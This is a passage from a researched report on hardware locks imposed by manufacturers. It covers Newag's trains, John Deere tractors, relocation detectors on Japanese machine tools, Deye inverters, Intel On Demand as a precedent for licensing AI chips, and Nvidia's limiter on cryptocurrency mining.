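
A missing licence might explain why SPS could not run a diagnostic program, but it does not explain why a train's software would count the days the train spent in a competitor's workshop, or why trains that SPS had not yet serviced had faults. According to Newag's own calendar of events, in June 2022 the railway reported faults that had appeared on two trains before they went for overhaul.

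The argument about motive is not decisive either. A business that brings in 5 per cent of sales can still be worth protecting, and Newag had bid more than $6 million for this one contract. But a company that depends on orders from public railways would have risked a lot for that income.

In December 2023 Newag also said that its competitors might have tampered with the software, and in April 2024 its spokesman told Woźniak that the source code contained no locking function. But Newag states in its own lawsuit that the researchers installed no modified software. By that account, the researchers did not write the locks, though this does not prove that Newag did.

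Woźniak also points to a warning displayed by the train, which Newag says shows that the researchers knew they were infringing its copyright. From what is known, the warning seems to have appeared when a train moved despite having recorded more than 21 days at a standstill, the same limit as in one of the locks. The display and the control computer are separate systems, so an outsider would have had to put the same number in both. When Woźniak asked what triggered the warning, Newag's spokesman replied that the company did not know because it was not the author.

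Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, found the researchers' conclusions credible. An independent laboratory could go further by building the program from Newag's source code and comparing it with copies taken from the trains. If the copies containing the locks matched an official release, Newag could hardly blame its competitors for adding the locks. Newag itself has recommended that owners check the integrity of their control software.

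### The lawsuits and inquiries

Newag has sued SPS and the three researchers in two courts. Both suits were undecided in March 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). The other positions in the table are older.

| Proceeding | Subject | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw lawsuit | PLN 6.45 million ($1.7 million) for copyright infringement and unfair competition | First hearing in August 2024, undecided in March 2026 |
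| Gdańsk lawsuit | PLN 5.1 million ($1.36 million), partly for damage to reputation | Undecided in March 2026 |
| Competition office (UOKiK) | Newag's market practices | Preliminary inquiry opened, no outcome reported by March 2026 |
| Rail regulator (UTK) | Whether the trains meet the rules | Said that they do |
| Criminal investigations | Suspects not named | Two reported in December 2024 |

According to Newag, the competition office had initially declined, in 2022, to open a case on a complaint from SPS because it considered the dispute a civil one. Radio Kraków's *Nie cichnie afera wokół firmy NEWAG* reported the regulator's position that the trains met European requirements and that servicing was a matter for the contract with the buyer. A train can meet those requirements and still contain a commercial lock, so this position does not address the researchers' main claim.

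By December 2024 there had been six official investigations and three parliamentary sessions, according to q3k's *We've not been trained for this*. At the sessions, operators said they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, a job that took Newag ten minutes. When asked how its technicians had done this, Newag told Woźniak only that they had restored the "integrity" of the systems through diagnostics, verification and validation. According to Gizmodo's *Polish Train-Bricking Scandal Reportedly Kept Under Wraps by Government Officials*, Onet also alleged that officials had known of the findings for a year before the public did, and that the matter had reached Mateusz Morawiecki, then the prime minister.

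The central issue in the copyright claim is decompilation, which means converting a program from machine code back into a form people can read. In Top System, the EU's Court of Justice held that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it to correct errors, even if that means disabling a function. Newag argues that this ruling does not apply to the trains because neither the railway nor SPS had a licence, so neither lawfully held the software. It also argues that the researchers corrected no error and only changed a stored value, which did not require decompilation.

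Woźniak's objection to the second argument is that nobody could have known which value to change without first studying the program. The first argument may be harder to answer. If a court accepted it, a company could own a train and its computer without having the right to find out why the train had stopped. A lawyer quoted by Woźniak thought the lawsuit might be meant to silence public criticism. Newag asked the Warsaw court to hold the trial in private, and the judge refused.

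### Finding a lock that the maker has not disclosed

When BMW charged for heated seats, drivers could complain, pay or buy another car, but a buyer who does not know about a lock can't do any of these. The railway compared the bids for the overhaul assuming that any competent workshop could return its trains to service. If the researchers are right, only Newag could be sure of doing so, and SPS's lower price was worth much less than it seemed. Some makers of machine tools also lock equipment that has been moved, but they tell the buyer.

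Ordinary acceptance tests would probably have missed these locks. A tester would have had to leave a train in a particular workshop for ten days, or run it on 21 November. Reading the software could reveal conditions that had not yet arisen, but it took hundreds of hours. It also depended on SPS having the trains in its workshop, spare computers to experiment on and a strong financial reason to pay for the work.

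An inspection covers only the software version that the inspectors read. Finding nothing unusual in one train was weak evidence about the next, because the versions differed. A later update could also add a lock or remove evidence of one, as apparently happened with the hidden unlock. A buyer would therefore need to repeat the inspection after each update and confirm, by attestation or by reading the memory again, that the equipment runs the approved version.

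With secure boot, the trains would have accepted only software signed by Newag, and the signature would have shown whether a version containing a lock was an official release. But a valid signature doesn't show what a program does. A maker can also encrypt its firmware so that outsiders can't read it, which is why Nvidia's assurances about hidden controls in its chips are hard for a customer to check.

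Buyers could ask for access to the software before they sign. Woźniak proposes that anyone should be free to inspect and change software in publicly funded equipment, or at least that the operator should receive the source code, full documentation and permission for its contractors to modify the program. Public buyers have the purchasing power to demand this. In January 2026 the region of Lesser Poland ordered seven more Impuls trains for PLN 382.6 million, according to Railway News' *Newag Secures PLN 382.6M Order For 7 EMUs From Lesser Poland* (2026). The order was placed under a framework agreement from September 2024, which came nine months after the researchers published their findings.

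## Tractors, machine tools and inverters disabled after theft, relocation or resale

The Polish trains stopped in Poland, where the railway had bought them, so a Polish court can decide who was responsible. Once a machine has crossed a border, its maker may have no court or police force to turn to, and a lock may be the only control left. Makers and dealers have used locks this way against soldiers who looted a Ukrainian tractor dealership and against factories that might pass machine tools to weapons programmes. One maker also appears to have used them against households whose solar equipment had come through the wrong distributor.

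### Farm machines taken from Melitopol

Russian forces occupied Melitopol, in south-eastern Ukraine, in early March 2022. Over the following weeks they emptied the local branch of Agrotek, a John Deere tractor and harvester dealer. A Ukrainian businessman told CNN's Fylyppov and Lister that the thieves sent equipment more than 700 miles to Chechnya, in southern Russia, then found they could not use it because it had been locked remotely.

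The thieves took 27 machines worth almost $5 million, according to the trade magazine Farm Equipment, but only some went to Chechnya. Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* reported that the looting began with two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seed drill. GPS tracked the machines as far as the village of Zakhan Yurt. King (2022) reported that the machines were sitting unused on a farm near Grozny, the Chechen capital.

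Accounts differ on who triggered the lock. Farm Equipment credited the dealership, while LADbible (2022) wrote that John Deere had disabled the machines. Both could be right if the dealer reported the theft and the maker's system sent the command. Most of the story comes from CNN's unnamed source, but DW provides some support for it, reporting that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose equipment the thieves also took, commented on the dealer's Facebook posts that the machines were remotely locked.

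CNN's source also said the thieves were trying to get past the locks, but none of these reports describes them succeeding. Thieves can still sell a disabled harvester's engine, tyres and electronics, so the lock only reduced what they gained, and it returned nothing to the dealer. The thieves might have kept the harvesters running if they had disconnected the machines' radio equipment in Melitopol, before anyone sent the command.

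Press reports describe a similar precaution against the seizure of chip factories. According to these reports, ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and its Taiwanese customer TSMC could remotely disable these machines if China invaded Taiwan.

### Deere's control over repairs

In the United States, the dispute over Deere's software has been about repair. On 15 January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and several states sued the company, according to Equipment World. Deere gave only its authorised dealers the fully functional version of Service Advisor, the program technicians use to diagnose faults. The commission wanted Deere to offer that version to independent repairers and to owners of large tractors and combines. In June 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case.

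Deere settled with the commission and five states on 8 July 2026. Insurance Journal's *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- For ten years, Deere must give farmers and independent repairers the same diagnostic and repair resources as its authorised dealers.
- It must share any new resource once more than half of those dealers have it.
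- It must instruct its dealers to supply these resources to anyone who wants them.
- It will pay $1 million.

Deere may charge for the tools, but only on "fair and reasonable" terms, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The National Agricultural Law Center noted after the announcement that the settlement still needed final court approval. The FTC lists the case as pending.

Deere's $99 million settlement of a separate class action had disappointed campaigners. 404 Media calculated that legal fees would leave about $79 million, or roughly $395 for each of more than 200,000 farmers. Willie Cade, who campaigns for farmers' right to repair, said that was less than the cost of a single dealer visit to a typical 500-acre farm. The commission's settlement gives farmers access to the tools, which is worth more than the payment to someone who has to repair a harvester mid-harvest.

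Wider access to repair tools could weaken protection against theft. If the program that clears faults could also remove an anti-theft lock, a thief with a copy could unlock a stolen machine. Deere could avoid this by keeping the unlocking function separate from the repair software and checking who owns a machine before unlocking it.

### Machine tools that stop when somebody moves them

Machine tools, which cut metal into precise shapes, offer a closer parallel to export controls on AI chips. A computer-controlled lathe can make car parts, but it can also make parts for mortar shells and cruise missiles, according to C4ADS's *War Machine* (2024), and for uranium-enrichment centrifuges, according to King's College London. Japanese companies therefore need a licence from the economy ministry, METI, to export the more capable models, but the licence covers only the first sale.

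The Japanese maker Yamazaki Mazak tried to close this gap with relocation detectors. In December 2007 it announced that it had begun installing them and would fit one to every machine it made, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007). Once moved, a machine with a detector will not run until Mazak supplies a code made for that machine. Vernyi, in *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*, imagined a dealer, acting for a client in Iran, offering to buy a machine from a factory owner in eastern Europe for 25 per cent more than the price of a new one, with no questions asked. If the machine had a detector, it would not work when it reached the client.

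Mazak went further than the law required, and the head of its American company conceded that it might lose some business or that buyers might worry about resale value. But doing nothing was also risky for makers. In the same year, Mitutoyo, a Japanese maker of measuring instruments, was fined about $350,000 for export violations and banned from exporting certain products for three years. Four of its former executives received prison sentences.

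Detectors work in different ways. A standard warning plate in JMTBA's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), guidance from the Japanese machine tool makers' association, tells owners that the machine will stop if they relocate it or if it vibrates beyond a set limit. DMG Mori, a German-Japanese company, uses GPS. According to DMG MORI's *Export Control*, the company releases a machine in three steps:

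1. Staff responsible for export control register the position where the customer will install the machine and the name of the employee who will go there.
2. That employee takes a GPS reading on the site.
3. If the two positions match, the employee unlocks the machine. If the customer has moved it without permission, it stays locked.

A detector of this kind in effect licenses the owner to operate the machine in one place. Unlike the lock on the stolen tractors, it needs no outside command, so the owner can't get around it by cutting off the machine's communications. Disconnecting the satellite receiver, which reportedly defeated the alleged location rule in the Polish trains, would not help either, because DMG Mori needs the machine's position to unlock it. A thief would have to bypass the lock itself, or deceive or bribe the employee who makes the visit.

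The burden falls mainly on honest owners. JMTBA advises them to call the supplier before they scrap a machine, merge with another company, go out of business, or evacuate a factory because of a disaster. An owner who is evacuating may have little time to ask permission, and will need the maker's help to resume production afterwards. A strong earthquake might also stop a vibration-sensitive machine that nobody has moved.

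### The export rules behind the lock

A foreign buyer of a controlled Japanese machine signs an assurance promising to use it only for civilian purposes and not to resell, transfer or re-export it without the exporter's consent. The need for consent can be inconvenient for a company that only wants to move a lathe between its own factories. Japan has offered exporters easier treatment if the machine has a relocation detector.

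METI's 2010 notice on prior consent, *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について*, sets out the conditions. If the machine has a relocation detector, the buyer need not promise to seek consent for moves within the same country that do not change who owns or uses it. In return, the maker must guarantee that the detector will catch any move from the floor where the machine was first installed, even to another floor of the same building. The maker also keeps the password and must get the exporter's consent before giving it out, and the exporter must check whether the buyer has broken the assurance. If the exporter and the maker are different companies, neither is allowed to release the machine alone.

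In 2014 the ministry went from rewarding detectors to requiring them for some sales to foreign dealers, who often stock machines before anyone knows who the final customer will be. It began to allow these sales to China, India and other places if the machines had detectors, but it imposed the same condition on places where makers had been selling without them. In CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), a committee of exporters asked the ministry to exempt seven of the places where makers had been selling without detectors: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam.

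The exporters said that a detector made small lathes too expensive to compete. Because only certain people may enter the password, companies without a local service network had to send staff from Japan. The ministry had justified the requirement by citing constant breaches of the assurances, and the exporters replied that it should punish the dealers responsible instead of burdening everyone. Punishing those dealers would be fairer, but it would happen only after a machine had gone missing, while a detector can stop the machine from working once it has been moved.

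The breaches continued, and JMTBA and CISTEC's *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021) acknowledged that almost all broken assurances involved machine tools. The two organisations asked the ministry not to count an unauthorised move as a breach if the detector had stopped the machine. The exporter would prove this with photographs of the whole machine, its locked screen and its serial number. They argued that a machine that cannot cut metal poses no security risk. This is true only while the machine stays locked, and photographs cannot rule out a later attempt by the new owner to unlock it.

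The industry gained a different concession in May 2025, when machines with detectors became eligible for a bulk licence covering exports to some countries (METI, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正*, 2025). Exporters with this licence do not have to apply separately for each shipment. Petrie suggested a similar bargain for AI chips.

### How machine tools still reached Russian arms plants

Ukraine's military intelligence service keeps a public database of foreign machines in Russian weapons factories. By October 2025 it had identified nearly 1,400 Western machine tools at about 160 plants, with DMG Mori the most common make, according to StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025). A count from April 2026 reached 1,635 machines at 218 plants (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Ukrainian Govt exposes foreign technology fuelling Russia's war*). These are minimum figures because the service finds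 machines in videos, contracts and procurement records and cannot see inside every factory.

More than 80 per cent of the machines in the earlier count had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion in February 2022. A relocation lock has no effect on a machine that stays where its maker installed it, whatever the factory uses it for. If these machines had needed operating licences, their makers could have stopped them after the invasion by refusing to renew the licences.

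DMG Mori also had its own factory in Ulyanovsk. After the company announced its withdrawal from Russia, former employees of three Russian subsidiaries sold 122 units of equipment without management's approval, according to its internal investigation. *Machines from German company apparently still traded in Russia* (Grothe, 2024) reported the same number. The Russian state took over the factory in 2024, and it resumed production for the arms industry. DMG Mori (2024) denied any part in illegal exports but could not rule out that third parties had delivered its machines to Russia. It also said that it was installing more relocation devices, so its claim to fit them to all machines probably does not cover many of those already in Russia.

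Newer machines have mostly travelled through third countries. C4ADS describes brokers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates who supply both Russian distributors and the Russian subsidiaries of foreign makers. Lathes made by the Japanese company Tsugami are the best-documented example. The Insider, citing Russian customs records, reports that deliveries rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024. Almost all of these machines were new, and most came through China.

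In August 2025 Ukraine's sanctions commissioner announced that a Japanese investigation had found more than 300 Tsugami machine tools missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies, and that about 30 had turned up in Russia (Prots, *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms*). Japan ordered Tsugami to end its contracts with the companies and to stop supporting the machines in Russia, because nobody could disable them remotely. Without spare parts and service, the machines should gradually become less accurate, but that could take years.

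Many of the lathes may never have come under Japanese export rules, because Tsugami also makes them in China. For StateWatch's *“Lost” Machines* (2025), journalists approached a Chinese dealer posing as buyers for a Russian radar manufacturer. The dealer would not supply a lathe from Japan but offered any model from Tsugami's Chinese subsidiary, without asking who would use it. Japanese parts can also reach Russia inside another company's machines. Moiseienko's *How Banned Japanese CNC Machine Tools Secretly Flow Into Russia’s War Machine* describes a 2025 offer to sell a Russian nuclear engineering company two Chinese lathes with controls made by Japan's Fanuc. Fanuc said it had banned all new business with Russia since March 2022.

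These investigations show which routes a relocation lock could have blocked, but none describes a lock stopping a machine in Russia or anyone defeating a lock.

| How the machine reached the arms plant | Reported example | What a relocation lock could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The maker sold it to Russia before the invasion | More than 80% of nearly 1,400 machines | Nothing, unless the plant moved it |
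| Former staff sold it inside Russia | 122 units of DMG Mori equipment | Kept it from running at a new site, if it had a lock |
| A company in a third country resold it | More than 300 missing Tsugami machines, about 30 of them traced to Russia | Kept it from running in Russia, if it had a lock and nobody released it there |
| A factory outside Japan built it | Lathes from Tsugami's Chinese subsidiary | Nothing, unless that factory also fitted locks |

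It also matters whether new machines leave the factory locked. A relocation detector that activates only after installation would not be triggered by a lathe shipped straight from a Chinese warehouse to Russia. A machine that stays locked until the maker's employee has checked its location in person, as DMG Mori's do, would still need that visit before it could run.

### Deye's solar inverters

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that household appliances use. In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in some American homes and displayed an error message. The apparent cause was a disagreement over who could sell them. The American company Sol-Ark sells inverters under its own name that contain Deye's hardware and software. Consumer Rights Wiki, a campaigning website, reports that Deye had an exclusive distribution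 agreement and intentionally disabled inverters over the internet. The affected owners had apparently bought Deye's equipment through other channels.

BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reported that inverters had shut down in all three countries, while those without an internet connection kept working. Deye disputed much of this, telling heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only "a few inverters" had displayed a message, that all of them were in the United States, and that it had not remotely controlled or affected them in any way. No independent count of the inverters has settled the dispute.

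Deye's denial could be literally true even if its software had stopped the inverters, because a device can check its serial number or location against a list and lock itself without anyone sending a command at the time. Someone would still have had to write that rule, and the owner would have had no electricity from the panels either way. If only connected inverters stopped, the check probably relied on information from a server.

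Sol-Ark said that it had no control over what Deye did, and complained that the message made it look responsible for supporting inverters it had not supplied. It offered the owners equivalent models at a reduced price until the end of December, which meant paying a second time, to the company whose exclusive rights were at issue. Two competitors, EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024), promised reliable products and said that references to exclusivity agreements in the messages had confused customers.

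The shutdown put the loss on owners who had not signed any distribution agreement and may not have known that one existed. If a dealer had sold Deye's inverters in breach of such an agreement, Deye or Sol-Ark could instead have sued the dealer or refused to honour the warranty. The shutdown was worse for owners living off the grid, who might have had no other source of electricity.

Governments have since begun to worry about remote access to inverters, because a manufacturer that can stop one house's inverter may be able to stop many at once. If 100,000 homes each fed 8 kilowatts into the grid, shutting off all their inverters together would remove 800 megawatts, about the output of a large power station. Grid operators keep reserves for the sudden loss of a power station, but an attacker could choose the worst moment and repeat the shutdown. The attacker might be an intruder using the company's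 own system, as in the Austin case.

Even a routine update can stop inverters by accident. heise online's *Balcony power plants* reported that an automatic Deye update had left some small systems unable to supply electricity, particularly where the owner had not connected an external relay. Inverters received the update even when their owners had blocked one of the internet addresses involved. Disconnecting an inverter from the internet would prevent this, but the owner would miss security fixes and could not check the system's output from a phone.

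## Intel's pay-to-activate processor features

The Deye owners lost equipment that had been working. Intel has used a milder lock on some of its processors. They always run, but some functions stay switched off until the customer pays for them. Intel tried this on home computers in 2010 and on servers from 2023, and dropped it both times, but IBM has sold locked processors to businesses for decades.

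### The $50 upgrade card

In September 2010, a reader of the technology site Engadget noticed a $50 Intel card at Best Buy, an American electronics chain. The card upgraded the processor in a Gateway desktop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Charging $50 to Unlock CPU's Full Features*. Ubergizmo's *Intel Processor Performance Upgrade Card Boosts Your Chip For $50* (2010) described the sale as a small pilot in parts of Canada, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States.

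The upgrade enabled Hyper-Threading, which lets each of the processor's two cores work on two tasks at once. It also increased the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, from 3 to 4 megabytes. The processor was the Pentium G6951, though some later accounts name it as the G6950. TechPowerUp's *Intel Wants $50 for Software Unlock of CPU Features* (2010) explains that the two were almost identical, but Intel had designed the G6951 to accept the upgrade.

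The owner ran a small installer, typed in the key from the card and restarted the computer, according to eWeek. TechPowerUp reported that Intel's activation server checked the key. Unlike Rigol's typed codes, such a key can be short and still hard to forge, because the server can compare it with a list of keys Intel has sold.

Intel presented the service as a way for people to upgrade without hiring a professional. According to a comparison cited in WikiChip's *Intel Upgrade Service*, the Pentium cost $99, or $149 with the card, and a Core i3, the next processor up, cost within about $15 of that total. The card therefore made sense only for somebody who already owned the Pentium, or for a company that wanted to speed up many computers without opening them.

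Hollister (2010), in *Intel wants to charge $50 to unlock stuff your CPU can already*, expected an "angry mob", and Goodhead (2010), in *Intel release CPU upgrade cards*, called the move bizarre. According to WikiChip, much of the criticism was a misunderstanding, because no other Pentium of that generation had Hyper-Threading enabled either. A G6951 buyer therefore got what any Pentium buyer got, plus the option of an upgrade. BMW later defended its heated seats with a similar argument and had as little success. Intel soon discontinued the service, according to TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go hardware upgrades*. The critics were the specialist press and enthusiasts, many of whom would never have bought a Gateway desktop, and none of these accounts gives sales figures.

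### How Intel On Demand worked

Intel returned to the idea with its Xeon server processors. In February 2022 an Intel engineer sent the developers of Linux, which most servers run, a driver for activating processor features after manufacture (Box 2022, *Intel Software Defined Silicon*). Intel later renamed the scheme Intel On Demand, according to Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features*.

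The Linux kernel documentation (2022) sets out the procedure:

1. The server's administrator writes a key certificate to permanent memory inside the processor. The processor will use this key to check activation files.
2. The administrator writes an activation file for the feature the customer has bought.
3. The processor's own hardware checks the file against the stored key. If the file passes, the processor changes its configuration.
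4. The administrator switches the server off and on again, because the feature becomes fully active only after a cold restart.
5. The administrator can then read back a "state certificate", which lists the licences on the processor.

Linux only passes the files to the processor, which checks them. An owner can rewrite any part of Linux, but that would not remove the check. Rigol's MSO5000 oscilloscopes lacked this protection.

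Intel (2022) published the licence format in its technical documents. Each licence contains its own identity number, the number of the one processor it is for, a list of features, and the type of upgrade the customer bought (one-time or metered). The format has no field for an end date or a usage allowance, so a one-time licence is an activation key, like those for oscilloscopes.

The processor also limits failed attempts. After a few failed files, it accepts no more until the server has been turned off and on again, and the failure counter is too small to allow a limit above seven. The licence memory can be updated only a limited number of times, and the processor reports when it has used 50, 75 and 90 per cent of those updates. A customer who buys one or two upgrades would hardly notice that limit, but a scheme that wrote a new licence every week would need more durable memory or a different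 way of storing licences.

### Buying and moving a licence

Customers dealt with the company that sold them the server. Lenovo's *Using Intel On Demand* (2024) explains that Lenovo could activate features in the factory, so a buyer who ordered them with the server never handled a licence. A customer who ordered features later received an authorisation code by e-mail, entered it on Lenovo's website with the server's serial number and the processor's identity number, and downloaded a file made for that processor. All processors in a server needed the same features.

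A licence tied to one processor is useless if that processor fails, so Lenovo let customers enter the old and new processors' identity numbers and download a replacement file. The source code of Intel's Linux activation tool (2022) shows that a licence can record the previous processor's number. However, Lenovo's instructions include no step for switching off the features in the old processor, and a defective processor may be unable to confirm that they are off. Lenovo apparently relied on its customers' honesty and its own records. Customers could also upload state reports showing what each processor contained, but Lenovo did not require them to.

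Six features were on offer. The packages in the table follow Lenovo's guide, Intel's product page and Fischer, in *Intel On Demand*.

| Feature | What it does | Package |
|---|---|---|
| QuickAssist Technology | Encrypts and compresses data, which frees the main cores for other work | Communications and storage |
| Dynamic Load Balancer | Shares out tasks among the cores | Communications and storage |
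| Data Streaming Accelerator | Moves data between memory, storage and the network | Communications and storage, or analytics, on some models |
| In-Memory Analytics Accelerator | Speeds up database searches and reduces the memory they need | Analytics |
| Software Guard Extensions | Keeps a program's data in private, encrypted areas of memory | Security |
| Virtual RAID on CPU | Combines several drives, for example so that data survives the failure of one | Separate, on fifth-generation Xeons only |

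Five of the six features speed up or protect particular kinds of work. A company that ran no large databases had no use for the analytics package, and Intel could argue that the company should not have to pay for it.

### Paying by use

Intel let customers pay once, either when they bought the server or afterwards (the "activation model"), or pay for use (the "consumption model"). Of the six companies named on Intel's page, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the hosting company phoenixNAP offered only the consumption model, Lenovo offered both, and Supermicro and two others offered only the activation model.

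Charging by use requires a count that the customer cannot falsify. Metered processors keep a master counter of the time they have been powered on, normally in seconds, and another counter for each feature. The master counter can only rise. The count goes into a "meter certificate", which Linux added support for in late 2022. At one tick a second, the master counter would take about 136 years to return to zero, so a customer could not reset it by waiting.

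The processor can also provide attestation. It computes a short fingerprint of the memory that holds the licences and another of the memory that holds the counts, and signs both on request. A provider can use the signed fingerprints to check whether the figures in a customer's report match those in the processor.

But the meter seems to have been used only for billing. The licence contains no usage allowance, so the processor has no limit at which to stop. If a customer did not pay the bill, the provider had to rely on the contract rather than a lock like the one on VISX's lasers.

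### No known break

There appears to be no publicly known break of On Demand. In *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, Killian hoped someone would one day find a "jailbreak" for these processors, so he had presumably not heard of one.

Intel's design avoided the mistakes that left other locks vulnerable. The activation file had room for a long signature, and Intel's documents describe 384-bit keys, which are far too long for the shortcut that works on Rigol's 56-bit key. According to the same documents, the stored key belongs to the server maker. If someone had stolen one maker's signing key, the theft might have affected only that maker's servers, unless owners could load the maker's certificate onto other servers.

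Still, the absence of a break is weak evidence that the lock was strong, because few people had much reason to attack it. Hobbyists unlocked their own oscilloscopes, but these servers mostly belonged to companies, which had warranties to lose and could buy the features legally. The processor might also have had a hardware flaw like the one researchers found in Tesla's AMD chip, but nobody seems to have published a test for one.

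### The end of On Demand

Intel did not formally announce that it was ending the programme. According to TechSpot, on 10 November 2025 Intel archived the online repository of technical documents, so anyone can still copy them but Intel will not update them. The news site Phoronix noticed this later and reported that Intel had also removed most On Demand pages from its website. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that some old PDF files remained and that Xeon 6, the generation after the two that supported On Demand, does not have it.

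The press has offered more explanation than Intel has for the programme's end. TechRadar writes that large cloud companies showed little interest in paying to unlock hardware they already owned, and that smaller firms worried about long-term costs and complexity. TechPowerUp's *Intel Kills Pay-to-Use "Software Defined Silicon" Initiative* makes a similar point about cloud companies. Neither article names a customer who refused or gives a sales figure. Tom's Hardware says it is unclear whether On Demand ever took off. Low demand is the most likely cause, since companies seldom abandon a growing source of revenue, but this is an inference from the programme's disappearance.

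The lock may also have reduced demand for the features Intel was trying to sell. Programs benefit from an accelerator only if developers write them to use it. Developers have less reason to support an accelerator that is switched off in many of the processors in service, and customers then have less reason to pay for it. Including the features in every processor would avoid this problem, though Intel has not given that as its reason.

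Customers who bought one-time licences should keep their features, because the licence is stored in the processor's memory and does not expire. Archiving documents does not shut down the servers that issue licences. But if a processor fails after its seller has closed the licensing website, the replacement will work but lack the features the customer paid for.

### Why businesses accept locked processors from IBM

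IBM sells its mainframes (the large computers on which many banks run their accounts) and Power servers with more processors than the customer has paid to use. The customer can pay to activate more of them permanently or for a limited time, such as a year-end rush. IBM also sells standby capacity at a lower price, for use if another of the customer's data centres fails. Businesses have bought this "capacity on demand" for more than twenty years, so they evidently do not reject locked hardware on principle.

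One possible explanation is that IBM's contracts are clear, so customers know before they sign that the machine contains processors they have not paid for, and on what terms they can use them. The shopper who found Intel's card at Best Buy in 2010 had no such agreement. But On Demand customers could also learn the terms in advance and have the features activated at the factory, so a clear contract explains little in their case.

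Price explains more, largely because of software costs. Companies pay for much of their mainframe software according to the capacity of the machine that runs it, so they can save a good deal of money every month by leaving a processor off. The lock therefore partly benefits the buyer, whereas a Xeon owner who left an accelerator locked saved only Intel's fee for it.

IBM's service also suits its customers better. An extra mainframe processor runs the programs a bank already has, and IBM can usually activate it without stopping the machine. On Demand customers had to restart the server and might have to adapt their software before they could use an accelerator. Temporary capacity is attractive for general computing because demand rises and falls, but a company that needs faster encryption probably needs it all year.

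IBM's customers may instead accept its terms because they cannot easily switch. Moving a bank's programs off a mainframe can take years and may fail, so their acceptance may be as weak a sign of approval as that of the surgeons who kept using VISX lasers. Xeon customers had more choice. They could pay more at the start for a processor with everything enabled, as Killian mentions, or buy from AMD.

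Dependence on IBM can't be the whole explanation, though. It explains why customers pay IBM one way or another, but not why they choose temporary capacity when they could buy the processors permanently. Those who choose it must find that it costs less or protects them better. It is harder to say how many would still choose it if they could easily leave IBM, since hardly any mainframe customers can.

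### On Demand as a precedent for AI chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would let governments stop very large AI training runs by restricting access to computing power. The pause button includes offline licensing, and the paper calls On Demand "a real-world precedent" for it. The paper was first published in June 2025, about five months before Intel archived the documents.

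The comparison holds for much of the technology. Intel released a commercial processor that accepts a signed file made for it alone, checks the file in hardware and reports its own use in a form that others can verify, all without needing a live connection to Intel. This shows that a chip maker can build these parts.

On Demand is a poor precedent for the part of offline licensing that would pause AI chips. A Xeon without a licence lacked only some extra functions, while an AI chip without one would have to stop or slow down severely. No On Demand licence expired, so the programme doesn't show what happens when renewals are late, when machines halt in the middle of a job, or when customers with millions of dollars at stake try to keep their machines running.

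The programme's commercial failure has limited bearing on such a proposal, because On Demand customers could decline to buy, a choice that a law or treaty would not give the owners of AI chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that manufacturers would probably build licensing into future chips only if the law required it. Intel's decision to leave On Demand out of Xeon 6 supports this view, since the company had already developed the technology and still dropped it.

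## Nvidia's mining limiter and its licences for shared GPUs

In 2021 Nvidia began selling graphics cards that ran games at full speed but slowed to about half speed when they mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Intel's customers could pay to unlock a processor's extra features, but nobody could pay to remove Nvidia's restriction. Nvidia also sells licences to run software that lets several people share one card. Without a licence, a user's share of the card slows down and eventually stops doing general computing.

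### Why Nvidia slowed down mining

A graphics processor, or GPU, performs many simple calculations at once, which made it useful for Ethereum mining as well as games. Mining computers competed to find a number that met a set condition, and the winner earned new coins. Each attempt is a hash, and a card's hash rate is the number of attempts it makes per second, usually given in millions (MH/s). During the mining boom of 2020 and 2021, miners bought gaming cards in bulk, often using automated programs to buy up online stock, and gamers struggled to find cards.

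On 18 February 2021, a week before the $329 GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that it would cut the card's Ethereum hash rate by about half so that more cards would reach gamers. Miners could instead buy a new product line, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), which had no display outputs and so was useless for games.

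Some readers of technology sites suspected that Nvidia mainly wanted to sell CMPs, and the figures give them some support. Wuebbling described the CMP as optimised for mining efficiency, but AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* listed the top model at 86 MH/s for 320 watts, while the RTX 3080 gaming card managed 98 MH/s for 224 watts. The CMP therefore used about 63 per cent more electricity per hash. AnandTech thought it would make financial sense only at a very low price, around $600. Miners had little reason to choose it while they could buy unrestricted gaming cards, so the limiter could have helped both gamers and Nvidia's sales.

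The limiter also drew the objection BMW later faced over its heated seats, with TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* arguing that someone who has paid for a card should be able to do anything with it at full speed. Nvidia avoided the mistake Tesla made with its used cars. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*, it told the press that it was not limiting cards it had already sold, so buyers of the RTX 3060 could know about the restriction before they paid.

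### How the limiter worked

The limiter was part of the driver, the program that lets a computer's operating system control the graphics card. When the driver detected specific features of Ethereum's mining algorithm, it slowed the card down.

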